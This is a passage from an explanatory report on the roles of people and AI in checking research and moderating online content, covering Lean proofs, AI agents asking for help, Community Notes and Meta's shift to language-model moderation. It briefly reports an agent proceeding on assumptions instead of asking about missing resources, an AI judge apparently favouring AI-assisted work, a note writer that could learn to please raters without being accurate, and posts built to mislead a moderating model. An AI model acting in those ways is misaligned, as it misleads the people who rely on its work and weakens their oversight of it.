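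The eight known results are another reason for human checking, because an agent may overlook an old paper that uses different terms, or reproduce an argument from its training data without recognising the source. A specialist may remember the result, but people miss old papers too. For example, the database had listed all eight problems as open.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can replace one part of the mathematicians' work, checking whether each step of a proof follows from the last. Someone first translates the statement and its proof into a formal language such as Lean. A small, widely tested program then checks every step against fixed logical rules and accepts the proof only if it has no gaps, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

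Checking the proofs in Lean could have exposed the 137 wrong ones, because nobody could have completed them there without repairing the mistakes. It would not have identified the eight results that were already known, and it would have helped with the 50 misread questions only if the formal statements expressed what Erdős meant.

Stating a theorem correctly in Lean is difficult. Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 equals 0. The claim that *a* − *b* = 0 only when *a* and *b* are equal is true in ordinary arithmetic but false when written with these numbers, and an AI could produce a valid disproof of it. A person therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions but can skip the proof, which saves a great deal of work when the statement is three lines long and the proof is 100 pages.

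The time that formal proofs save matters more as AI systems produce more mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. If a specialist needed two days to check each manuscript by hand, all 722 would take about six working years. Formal proofs let mathematicians spend that time on the remaining manuscripts, and on whether the formally proved results are new, correctly stated and worth knowing.

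Experimental science has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. As King notes, proof establishes a mathematical claim, whereas an empirical claim depends on experiments. Lean could verify the arithmetic in a Rietveld refinement, but it could not show that the powder contained the ordered compound.

### When agents ask for help

If reviewing the finished work comes too late, scientists could correct it along the way. Emami and colleagues reviewed AI-scientist systems and sorted them by the main way in which human feedback reaches them:

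- Feedback on the finished product. A person sets the question and judges the result.
- Feedback between phases. A person comments after the literature review, for example, or after the experiments.
- Feedback on the plan. A person changes or approves the planned steps before the agent carries them out.
- Feedback at any time. A person can interrupt the agent and redirect it.

The first group was the largest, with seven of the review's 19 representative systems, including Kosmos. The other groups had four each. Feedback on the A-Lab's finished product would have come after a program had already used its reading of earlier samples to choose new recipes, so an error in one reading could have affected later experiments.

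Being able to interrupt an agent helps only if a person is watching or the agent asks for help at the right moment. Emami and colleagues tested whether an agent based on GPT-5-mini would ask for help on ten tasks that each ran from an idea to a report. When its instructions encouraged questions, the agent asked only one across all ten tasks. It made assumptions instead, even when resources it needed were missing. When the instructions required a question before every action, it asked 92 questions, but only 4% of them sought a correction to its work.

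The agent's score fell from 0.39 without questions to 0.24 with the 92 questions. Every question got the same automatic message telling the agent to continue, so the drop doesn't show that human feedback is harmful. The test shows that this agent was poor at deciding when to ask, but not how much good answers would have helped.

Studies can also credit people with gains that have another cause. In *HLER* (2026), Zhu and Wang present a system for economics research in which a person chooses the research question and later approves or rejects the paper. Of the questions the system proposed, 87% were feasible with the available data, compared with 41% for the same language model without the system's method. The system did better because it had shown the model which variables the dataset contained and how they were distributed. Human judgement did not produce the gain, since the comparison covered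 the questions before anyone chose among them.

### An experiment with student teams

*Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) compared student teams that worked with AI and teams that worked only with people. Each of the 35 teams wrote a one-page research proposal on language technology and machine learning, then submitted a revised version a week later. Human reviewers rated all 70 proposals from 1 to 5.

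| | First version | Revised version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with AI | 3.39 | 3.52 | +0.13 |
| Teams without AI | 3.29 | 3.53 | +0.24 |

The teams with AI scored 0.04 points higher on average across both versions (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.40), so either group could have had a modest advantage. The two groups also worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases. If one group had easier questions, that could have hidden a real difference or created a false one.

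The evidence that revision helps is stronger, because it compares each team's scores on the same question before and after revising. Scores rose by 0.18 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.30). The teams without AI improved more, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a second look from that of an extra week's thought. It tests whether an AI is as useful a partner as another student. It had no proposals written by one person alone or by AI alone, so it can't show augmentation or synergy.

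Chen and colleagues also had four language models rate the proposals. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human panel's average scores, with a typical difference of 0.48 points. But it agreed with the panel on the best proposal for each research question 55% of the time, compared with 70% for individual human reviewers. The human figure is somewhat inflated because each reviewer's own ranking counted towards the panel's average.

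GPT-4.1 rated the proposals from teams with AI 0.18 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.35), while the human reviewers saw a difference of only 0.04. The researchers conclude that this AI judge favoured AI-assisted work. If so, a laboratory that used an AI to rate its ideas could overestimate how much AI had improved them. But the two gaps did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for this bias is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The AI judge may also have responded to a real difference that the human reviewers missed. Carrying out the proposed studies would help show which ratings were better, but the experiment stopped at the proposals.

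## How should borderline posts be judged when people disagree?

No later test can show whether a joke was hateful, the way a biopsy can show whether a radiologist read a mammogram correctly. A moderation decision can be judged accurate only against a chosen standard, such as a written rule, a panel's vote or a community's norms. These standards can lead to different decisions on the same post, so a platform has to choose one before it can measure whether AI, moderators or the two together are most accurate.

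### One post, three standards

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, discuss this post: "These people have completely lost touch with reality and are destroying everything we built." The post doesn't identify the people.

If the platform's rule bans attacks on people because of their religion or ethnicity, a moderator who follows it leaves the post up, because the post names no religious or ethnic group. If the rule instead bans degrading language about any group of people, she removes it.

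A panel's answer may depend on who is on it. The people who labelled this post disagreed strongly, with a disagreement score of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. If six out of ten panellists want the post removed, a moderator who keeps it counts as wrong. If two people who would keep the post replace two of those six, the same moderator counts as right.

Different communities may also read the same post differently. Members of a political debate forum may see an ordinary complaint about the government, while members of a refugee support group may assume that "these people" means them.

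Reading the rest of the conversation would resolve some of the disagreement. Much of it may disappear if "these people" are a company's directors, but if they are recent immigrants, people will still differ on whether a harsh political complaint amounts to hate.

### Giving the rules to a language model

The written rule is the easiest of the three standards to automate. In an approach called policy-as-prompt, the platform puts its policy in an LLM's prompt and asks the model to apply it to each post. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a developer's policy and returns a decision with an explanation.

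The main attraction of using an LLM to judge posts is that a platform can change its rules quickly. To change how an ordinary classifier treats attacks on unnamed groups, a developer has to collect new labels and retrain it. With an LLM, the platform can add a sentence to the prompt saying that such an attack breaks the rules if the conversation shows which group is meant. The platform still has to test the wording, and the LLM can apply the new rule only if it is given the conversation as well as the post.

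Large language models (LLMs) are often too slow and expensive to check every post. Platforms typically use them for cases that smaller models handle badly, such as sarcasm, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). LLMs can also summarise long threads for human reviewers and draft explanations of decisions.

A single model may apply a policy more consistently than hundreds of moderators, but it can also keep repeating the same mistake. Kath and colleagues describe a study of older models in which Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too few posts as abusive, while LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too many. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and wordings of the instructions. A platform that switches models could therefore become stricter or more lenient even if its policy stays the same.

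Neumann and colleagues argue that written instructions don't control a model reliably enough to govern a community. The model developer's instructions take priority over the platform's, and a post can contain text designed to mislead the model.

Their larger objection is that moderation involves more than applying rules. Moderators discuss hard cases and users appeal decisions, and both can lead a community to revise its rules. Volunteer forum moderators learn how members talk by making decisions every day, and they would lose some of that knowledge if a model decided instead. They might also reword their rules to suit the model, or keep its instructions secret so that people can't get around them. Members would then find it harder to know which rules apply.

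This is an argument rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how often these harms occur. It is also about policy-as-prompt used on its own. A platform could have an LLM apply the policy, let users appeal to a person, and have moderators discuss the kinds of posts users appeal most. Neumann and colleagues would go further and let LLMs only assist or supplement human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for a mistake.

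### Predicting when the model is wrong

If people can review only some posts, the platform must choose which. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) have an LLM answer each moderation question with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the definition is inconclusive. A second, much simpler model then estimates how likely the answer is to be right from the probabilities the LLM assigned to the possible digits, its stated confidence, and whether it answered 2 or 3. If the estimate is too low, the post goes to a person.

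The last two digits distinguish two of the sources of ambiguity described at the start. For the post about "these people", a 2 would suggest that a reviewer should look at the whole conversation, and a 3 that the policy team should decide whether unnamed groups count. The experiments did not test whether the LLM identifies the right source.

The researchers, most of whom work for the company Zefr, used 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. They compared their method with three standard measures of confidence, such as the gap between the probabilities of the LLM's two most likely answers. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini's test answers about the texts. There were about 900 answers, of which 150 were wrong. The figures in the last column are derived from the published scores.

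| Method | Answers sent to a person | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two likeliest answers | 331 | 117 |
| Second model | 148 | 105 |

The second model caught nearly as many errors with less than half the reviews. Bachar and colleagues report that this cut the expected cost from $132 to $38, compared with $127 for trusting every answer. But their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it removes the cost of the error and then subtracts the same amount as a saving.

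They price a review at about 64% of the cost of an error. If we count each caught error once and assume that reviewers are always right, escalation is cheaper than trusting the LLM throughout only when more than 64% of the escalated answers are wrong. For the texts, 71% were wrong, so escalation was slightly cheaper. For the videos, about 48% (38 of 80) were wrong, so trusting the LLM would have been cheaper. Escalation would be cheaper for the videos too if a review cost less than about 48% as much as an error.

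The benefit also depended on the LLM. For two Qwen models and one Llama model, the second model saved nothing on the videos compared with the best standard measure.

The method finds posts where the LLM's answer differs from the recorded label, but these may not be the posts people disagree about. When the LLM sides with a narrow majority of labellers, its answer counts as correct, so the second model would learn not to send similar posts to reviewers.

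### Looking at how AI agents disagree

Wawer and Chudziak look for the divisive posts directly. They told each of five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano to focus on a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy, or agent, decided whether to keep or remove a post and wrote down its reasons. A program then measured how similar the reasons were. The agents counted as agreeing if at least four reached the same decision.

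The researchers were most interested in posts on which the agents gave similar reasons but reached different conclusions, because the disagreement may come from a conflict of values. In the post about "these people", for example, the agents identified the same degrading language, reference to a group and political context. Those focused on harm and community norms recommended removing the post, while those focused on free expression and the law recommended keeping it.

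The test used 1,000 items from a hate speech collection that keeps each labeller's answer:

| Agents' conclusions | Agents' reasons | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Same | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Different | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

As the researchers expected, people disagreed most about posts where the agents gave similar reasons but reached different conclusions. But whether the agents' conclusions matched mattered much more than whether their reasons were similar. Human disagreement averaged 0.74 when the conclusions differed and 0.38 when they matched. Among posts with different conclusions, it averaged 0.81 when the reasons were similar and 0.73 when they were not.

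The researchers then used the method to pick out the quarter of posts with the most human disagreement. It scored 0.59 on F1, the measure used earlier for the chest X-rays, while flagging every post would score 0.40. The best alternatives that also needed no training on human disagreement scored 0.51. A classifier trained on 200 labelled posts scored 0.56, though it did slightly better than the method on the other measures. The method beat using the similarity of reasons alone by 7 to 9 points with each of three LLMs, but this advantage disappeared when all five agents had the same instructions.

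Wawer and Chudziak warn that the agents' written reasons may be rationalisations, and that people may disagree because a post is unclear or because someone labelled it carelessly. The method also requires five LLM answers per post.

Neither of these studies tested whether reviewers make better decisions about the posts they receive.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets a platform choose whose judgement counts. The system learns how each person who labelled the training data tends to respond, then predicts how that person would score a new comment for toxicity, from 0 to 4. The platform specifies the make-up of a 12-person jury, for example by gender, race and politics. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description and averages the predicted scores within each one. The verdict is the median of those averages, and the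 comment counts as toxic if that median is 1 or more.

Suppose six jurors would score the post about "these people" 1.4 and the other six would score it 0.4. The average is 0.9, so the post stays up. If the platform replaces two of the lenient jurors with strict ones, the average rises to 1.07 and the post comes down. The system can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows how much the decision depends on who is on the jury.

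Predicting each labeller's answer worked better than predicting one answer for everyone. The typical error was 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The standard classifier was especially inaccurate for Black labellers, with a typical error of 1.12 points, which fell to 0.65 with individual predictions.

The researchers asked online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of them. On average, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the training data, and they reversed about 14% of the standard classifier's decisions. The reversed decisions tended to involve more divisive comments, on which two randomly chosen labellers disagreed 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the other comments. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better, because showing that would require a standard independent of both the juries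 and the classifier.

Gordon and colleagues raise several objections to their own system. Whoever chooses the jury can exclude the people a comment attacks, and a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. The system predicts each juror's vote separately, so it leaves out the discussion in which real jurors may change their minds. Reserving seats for a group can also suggest that its members think alike, even though the verdict may depend on which members the system draws.

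The system also needs personal information about labellers, which could leak, and a platform could blame an unpopular decision on the jury it designed. The researchers recommend that platforms publish the make-up of their juries so that users can challenge it. Users would still be challenging predicted opinions, because none of the jurors has seen the post.

### Asking people who usually disagree

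Community Notes, a system on the social network X, adds context to misleading posts without removing them. Volunteers write short notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The scoring program estimates how helpful each note is after allowing for the raters' viewpoints. In simplified form,

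predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

Suppose all 80 raters from one side like a note and all 20 from the other side don't. A simple vote gives it 80% approval. The program attributes the split to the raters' slant and estimates 50% approval from someone midway between the sides. A note that 70% of each side likes would therefore rank higher, although it has fewer supporters.

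Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose Community Notes, while people's ratings still decide which ones appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) is X's own account of the largest such program, written by the people who built it. In June 2026, the program wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, and its notes received 22% of the ratings. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note proposed by a person and 30% had none proposed by an AI.

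The researchers conclude that AI notes add to what people write. The 42% figure isn't enough to establish this, because volunteers may have skipped posts that already had an AI note. The program proposed its note first on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed one.

People's ratings keep most AI notes from appearing. Between 8% and 11% of the posts for which the program submitted a note displayed it, depending on how many users had asked for one. But many notes fail because too few people rate them, not because raters reject them. The program also deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Its developers trained it to write notes that raters find helpful, so it could learn to please raters without being accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that judged 97% of the notes it checked entirely accurate,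 but AI programs could not yet write notes at that time.

In an independent test, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

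Only 13% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of the human notes. The AI could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes often arrived later and received fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores, and the difference in the share reaching helpful status was not statistically significant.

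Critical raters marked AI notes as "not needed" more often than human notes (37% compared with 26%), often because the AI had taken a joke, satire or an opinion literally. The AI could check the facts in a post but sometimes missed that nobody would take the post as a factual claim.

X has also tried having people improve an AI's draft. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of such notes on 10,600 posts. The AI often adopted factual corrections and added context, but rarely acted on subjective views about policy. The notes generally became more helpful with revision, especially after someone challenged the draft's main claim. Even so, they reached helpful status less often than notes written by people or AI alone. They mostly covered posts that had attracted no other notes, and many received too few ratings, so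 this result doesn't show that collaboration makes notes worse.

Community Notes also has weaknesses that better drafts wouldn't fix. De and colleagues cite research showing that biased raters can manipulate the system and that notes tend to appear on topics that are easier to check. Requiring agreement between opposing sides may leave the most contested posts without a note.

The post about "these people" makes no clear factual claim that a note could correct, and people with different politics may never agree on whether it is hateful. Community Notes can handle such disagreement by not showing a note, but a moderator deciding whether to remove the post has no neutral option, because leaving it up is one of the two disputed answers.

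## What happened when platforms replaced human reviewers with AI?

In 2020, YouTube let automated systems remove many videos that people would normally have checked first. Removals nearly doubled within a quarter, and the number of videos reinstated on appeal roughly quadrupled. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has since begun a more lasting change, giving large language models much of its reviewers' work. It reports that the models make fewer mistakes than people on average, but that average doesn't show how well the models judge ambiguous posts. Users and employees describe serious errors, though their reports can't show how common these are.

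### YouTube sends its reviewers home

YouTube normally uses machine learning to find videos that may break its rules, then has people assess them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of automatically flagged videos every quarter.

In March 2020, the company began sending reviewers home because of the pandemic. It let its systems remove more videos without human review, knowing that some would be harmless. Limiting removals to the number its remaining staff could check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. The company accepted especially low accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

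The table's figures for late 2019 come from Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*, and those for 2020 come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. Both outlets took their figures from YouTube's quarterly reports.

| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
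| Removals appealed | 109,000 | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 23,000 | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 22% | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated per 1,000 removed | 4 | 7 | 14 |

The 2019 column is only a rough baseline, because YouTube later corrected its appeal and reinstatement figures for that quarter. The next column already includes the first weeks of the change.

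By September 2020, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020). YouGov reports that Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said computers lacked people's ability to understand cultural context and nuance.

This natural experiment was not a clean comparison of AI with people. YouTube removed the human check and also chose a lower threshold for removing videos, so the figures combine the effects of both changes. The pandemic may also have changed what people uploaded. With a higher threshold, the same systems would probably have removed fewer harmless videos and missed more harmful ones.

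### Why appeals give a distorted picture

When someone appeals a removal on YouTube, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision re-examines the video, according to YouTube's *Transparency Report*. In the second quarter of 2020, these reviewers reversed half of the removals they looked at.

The appeals figures aren't enough to establish how many removals were wrong overall. Creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and someone whose harmless video has disappeared has more reason to appeal than someone who knowingly broke the rules. YouTube would have wrongly removed 5.7 million videos that quarter if the 50% rate applied to every removal, but only 161,000 if every removal that nobody appealed was correct.

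The success rate of appeals can be much higher than the share of removals that were mistaken. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 videos, 100 of them by mistake. If 30% of the creators whose videos were wrongly removed appeal, and 3% of the others do, the platform receives 57 appeals, 30 of them justified. If only the justified appeals succeed, the success rate is 53%, although 10% of the removals were mistaken. With 40 mistaken removals and the same appeal rates, the success rate would be 29%.

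The success rate of appeals also depends on who appeals. YouTube gave no strikes (penalties that count towards closing a channel) for most videos it removed without human review, so creators who had broken the rules had less to gain from appealing. Unsuccessful appeals fell from about 20 per 1,000 removals to 14. If they had stayed at the earlier level, the success rate would have risen to about 41% instead of 50%. The doubling of reinstatements per 1,000 removals is therefore better evidence than the success rate that mistakes became more common, although it also depends on how many creators appealed wrongful removals.

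It is unclear whether a higher success rate for appeals is good or bad. Matt Koval, YouTube's creator liaison, compared the company's 22% rate for late 2019 with 19.2% at Reddit and 24.2% at Facebook. According to Tubefilter, he said a very high rate would suggest many mistaken removals, while a much lower one would suggest that YouTube never corrected its mistakes.

Instagram removed about 440,000 posts for alleged terrorist content in the first quarter of 2020, and users appealed around 8,100 of these removals. In the second quarter it removed more than 380,000 but had no appeals, because the pandemic had severely limited the process, according to the digital rights group EFF. Since appeals normally lead to the vast majority of reinstatements, a drop in reinstatements would have been weak evidence about the accuracy of removals.

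Appeals against removals also can't reveal harmful posts that a platform leaves up. Researchers can look for these by reporting posts and recording what happens. In January and February 2026, researchers at the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported hateful and extremist content to Instagram, which removed 7% of it, according to Israel National News. The group chose the content and decided what counted as hateful, so the figure depends on the group's standard. The test also took place before Meta announced its new AI systems, so it can't show whether those systems miss more harmful posts or fewer.

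### What Meta's earlier automation got wrong

Before Meta turned to language models, automated systems already made most moderation decisions on its platforms. Classifiers decided whether to leave a post up, take it down or send it to a person. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, described several failures of this system in a 2024 paper on its past cases, *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*.

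In one case, a classifier removed an Instagram post that showed women how to recognise breast cancer. Meta's rules allow nudity for medical education, but the classifier did not account for the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. Meta then improved its detection of such signals. Over 30 days in 2023, this contributed to a further 2,500 posts going to human reviewers instead of being removed automatically. The paper doesn't report how many of those posts the reviewers kept, so it is unclear how much human review helped.

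Classifiers also missed coded attacks. A post in Polish showed a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about curtains that hang themselves. Meta left it up until the Oversight Board intervened. A moderator who recognised the flag and the reference to suicide could have understood the post as an attack, though someone who missed them might have seen only a strange joke.

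During the war between Israel and Hamas that began in October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence threshold at which its classifiers removed posts from the region. Like YouTube in 2020, it accepted more wrongful removals to miss fewer violations. One of the removed posts showed the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta removed the post and rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier's score, without human review of either decision.

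Automation can multiply a human reviewer's mistake. A reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of banned images, and Meta's systems then automatically removed copies of it. When 215 users appealed, reviewers sided with 98% of them, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank, so its systems kept removing copies until the Oversight Board took up the case.

Users can supply context that neither a classifier nor a reviewer has. On the Board's advice, Meta let people explain in an appeal why they had posted something. In February 2024, it received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and about 80% of those appealing used this option. One in five of them said they wanted to raise awareness, and one in three said the post was a joke. These explanations help a reviewer see which question to consider, though they don't prove that the removals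 were wrong, since someone can call an attack a joke.

### Meta gives more decisions to language models

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely more on advanced AI and less on outside moderation firms. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are based on large language models.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised a gradual change, putting AI first only where it had consistently outperformed the company's existing systems in every test. The new systems would cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. The announcement gave no accuracy figures by language, so it doesn't show how well the new systems judge content in each one.

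People would still write the rules, train and test the models, and make the most complex decisions. Many of them would therefore be teaching or evaluating the AI, and fewer would check its decisions on individual posts.

By June, language models were already handling half of Meta's requests for human review, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the handover of half the requests to 2025, in which case much of the change would have come before the announcement.

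If these requests include posts that older classifiers had passed to a person, AI is now deciding cases that Meta once considered too uncertain for automation. Decisions could still improve, because a language model can read a thread or recognise slang in ways older classifiers can't, but that depends on how accurate the model is on those cases.

Meta trained the models partly on decisions reviewers made in past appeals. This lets a model learn from corrections, but only for the decisions people appeal. Because slang and politics change, a company that stops collecting new human judgements will eventually test its models against outdated ones.

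The *Financial Times* also reported that Meta had told staff to replace Google's Gemini with its own model, Muse Spark. Models differ in strictness, so a switch like this calls for new tests. Employees complained that Meta was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of performance. The company denied this, and also denied that the main purpose was to save money.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" can mean

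Meta's main evidence is its latest tests, in which it says the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more actual violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). In 2025, Meta had claimed only that language models were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*.

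The two results are more impressive together than separately, because catching more violations normally means more wrongful removals too. Meta's systems improved on both counts if "mistakes" means wrongful removals, but if the term also covers missed violations, some of the 13% could be the same improvement counted twice.

Meta reported larger gains for particular kinds of content. In early tests, AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and had an error rate more than 60% lower. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. User reports of accounts impersonating well-known people fell by 80% after Meta applied AI to the problem.

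The impersonation figure measures complaints. It could fall because Meta removed more impostors, which would be a real benefit, but it doesn't measure how many genuine accounts Meta removed by mistake. Scams and impersonation may also suit automation better than hate speech does, because investigators can often establish who owns an account or whether a web address is fake, while people may still disagree about an insult even when they know all the facts.

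An AI can make fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers and still do worse on those disputed posts. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes on 1,000 posts, with 60 on 900 clear posts and 40 on 100 ambiguous ones. An AI that made 37 mistakes on the clear posts and 50 on the ambiguous ones would make 87 in total, which is 13% fewer overall but 25% more on the ambiguous posts. In the same way, an AI could do worse on posts in a minority language and still make fewer mistakes overall if most of the test posts are in English.

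Nobody outside Meta can tell from the published averages whether this is happening. Infobae (2026) notes that the accounts it consulted omit what counted as a mistake and which languages the tests covered, and that no one has independently verified the results. Meta says it compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. If those reviewers disagreed about a post, the AI's score would depend on whose answer Meta treated as correct.

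The total number of mistakes can rise even when the rate falls. If the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but the platform uses it to make 20% more decisions, the total rises by about 4%. The total would stay the same if the number of decisions rose by roughly 15%.

Meta's figures compare AI alone with people alone. They don't measure how well AI would perform if people reviewed its least certain decisions, or how well reviewers would perform with AI's help. Even if AI performs better than Meta's reviewers overall, the company could lose accuracy by removing people from the cases they judged better than AI.

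### What users and employees report

The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) retells several stories from a July 2026 *New York Times* report on people who had lost their accounts. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion for alleged fraud and deception. A week after Hanson appealed, the company rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't ask for another review.

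Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken control of them. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta employees on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after the newspaper intervened. Judging the case correctly required knowing who controlled the accounts, which a model could not determine from the posts alone.

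Meta responded that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these bans are evidence about the systems Meta is replacing, and its new systems might have avoided some of the mistakes. The cases still show how hard it was to get a mistake corrected.

In the *Guardian* on 25 November, employees described problems with the newer systems. According to Harrison Dupré, they said the AI often failed to understand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said users found it harder than before to reach someone who could help, even if they knew a person at the company.

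Harrison Dupré writes that the staff cuts left some teams with two-thirds or half of their former staff, while Infobae writes that they left some with a half or a third. The employees, who spoke anonymously, see the failures that reach their teams, so they can identify kinds of error better than they can estimate how often each occurs. Their complaint about other languages is compatible with Meta's average, which could improve even if accuracy fell in languages with few test posts.

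Infobae also cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, which recorded 657 incidents across several platforms in 44 countries between January and June 2026. Meta accounted for 514 of these, or about 86 a month, up nearly fivefold from about 18 a month in 2025, when the total for Meta was 210. Some press accounts compare that 210 with the 657, which includes incidents on other platforms.

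This count includes only cases that one group could document. It would rise if more people heard of the group, and it doesn't show that each removal was wrong or that AI made the decision. Among the 296 incidents where someone reported an appeal, the group documented a response in only 98, and it is unclear whether a person wrote any of those responses.

### Does a person decide the appeal?

Meta promised in its March announcement that people will make the final decision on appeals of disabled accounts, but The Next Web claimed in a headline that the only way to appeal is "more AI". Hanson received a rejection after a week but had no way to see whether a person or a program had written it, and either could have taken that long.

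Other users have stronger grounds to suspect that no person reviewed their appeals. The Oversight Board invited public comments for its first case on a disabled account and received more than 750 that met its terms. Many people described appeals that Meta denied within moments, too quickly for anyone to have read an explanation. One comment in the Board's *Public Comments Portal* describes the appeal as feeling like "a second automated step".

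People who lose an account are much more likely to comment than people whose appeal succeeded, and some of these decisions may predate Meta's promise. A program may also reject many appeals first, leaving a person to decide only those that go further. To settle the matter, Meta would have to publish how many appeals a person opened, how long they spent on each and how often they reversed the decision.

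The Board decided the case in June 2026 (Oversight Board, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, 2026). Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after it posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban and found the images were credible threats, with nothing to suggest they were rhetorical.

The Board was concerned about how long Meta had taken. The journalist had to complain to Meta employees she knew, which a user without contacts there could not have done. Human reviewers on an internal team then removed a post that insulted her, but they identified the two threats, the most dangerous posts, only after a second complaint.

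The Board suggested that Meta might have missed the threats because its reviewers lacked specific guidance. Meta told them to consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which reviewers could apply differently. Very detailed rules can also cause errors, because reviewers who follow them mechanically may overlook signs of danger. The Board therefore asked for a more detailed framework that leaves room for judgement.

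The Oversight Board wrote that an appeal is not effective if the platform puts the same inputs through the same automated process and expects a different result. If 100 people appeal against mistaken bans, an identical rerun rejects all 100 appeals. A human reviewer who recognised 80% of the mistakes would reject 20, but would need access to the evidence that shows the bans were wrong.

The Board wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing. It accepts that better AI could help assess those explanations, and asks platforms to prioritise human review in "edge cases". This matters most for violations that lead to a permanent ban after a single offence, because a user banned by mistake loses much more than one post.

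The Board issued these points as guiding principles because the case was a pilot, though some press reports call them recommendations. It expects to make formal recommendations in later cases. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that Meta welcomed the decision. The Board's charter still doesn't let it hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts, so it can rule on a ban only when Meta refers one.

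### What European law requires

Users in the European Union have a stronger right to human involvement. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, users can complain to a platform about a removed post or a suspended account. The platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and may not rely solely on automation. This requirement applies when the user complains, so a program can still make the initial decision to remove a post.

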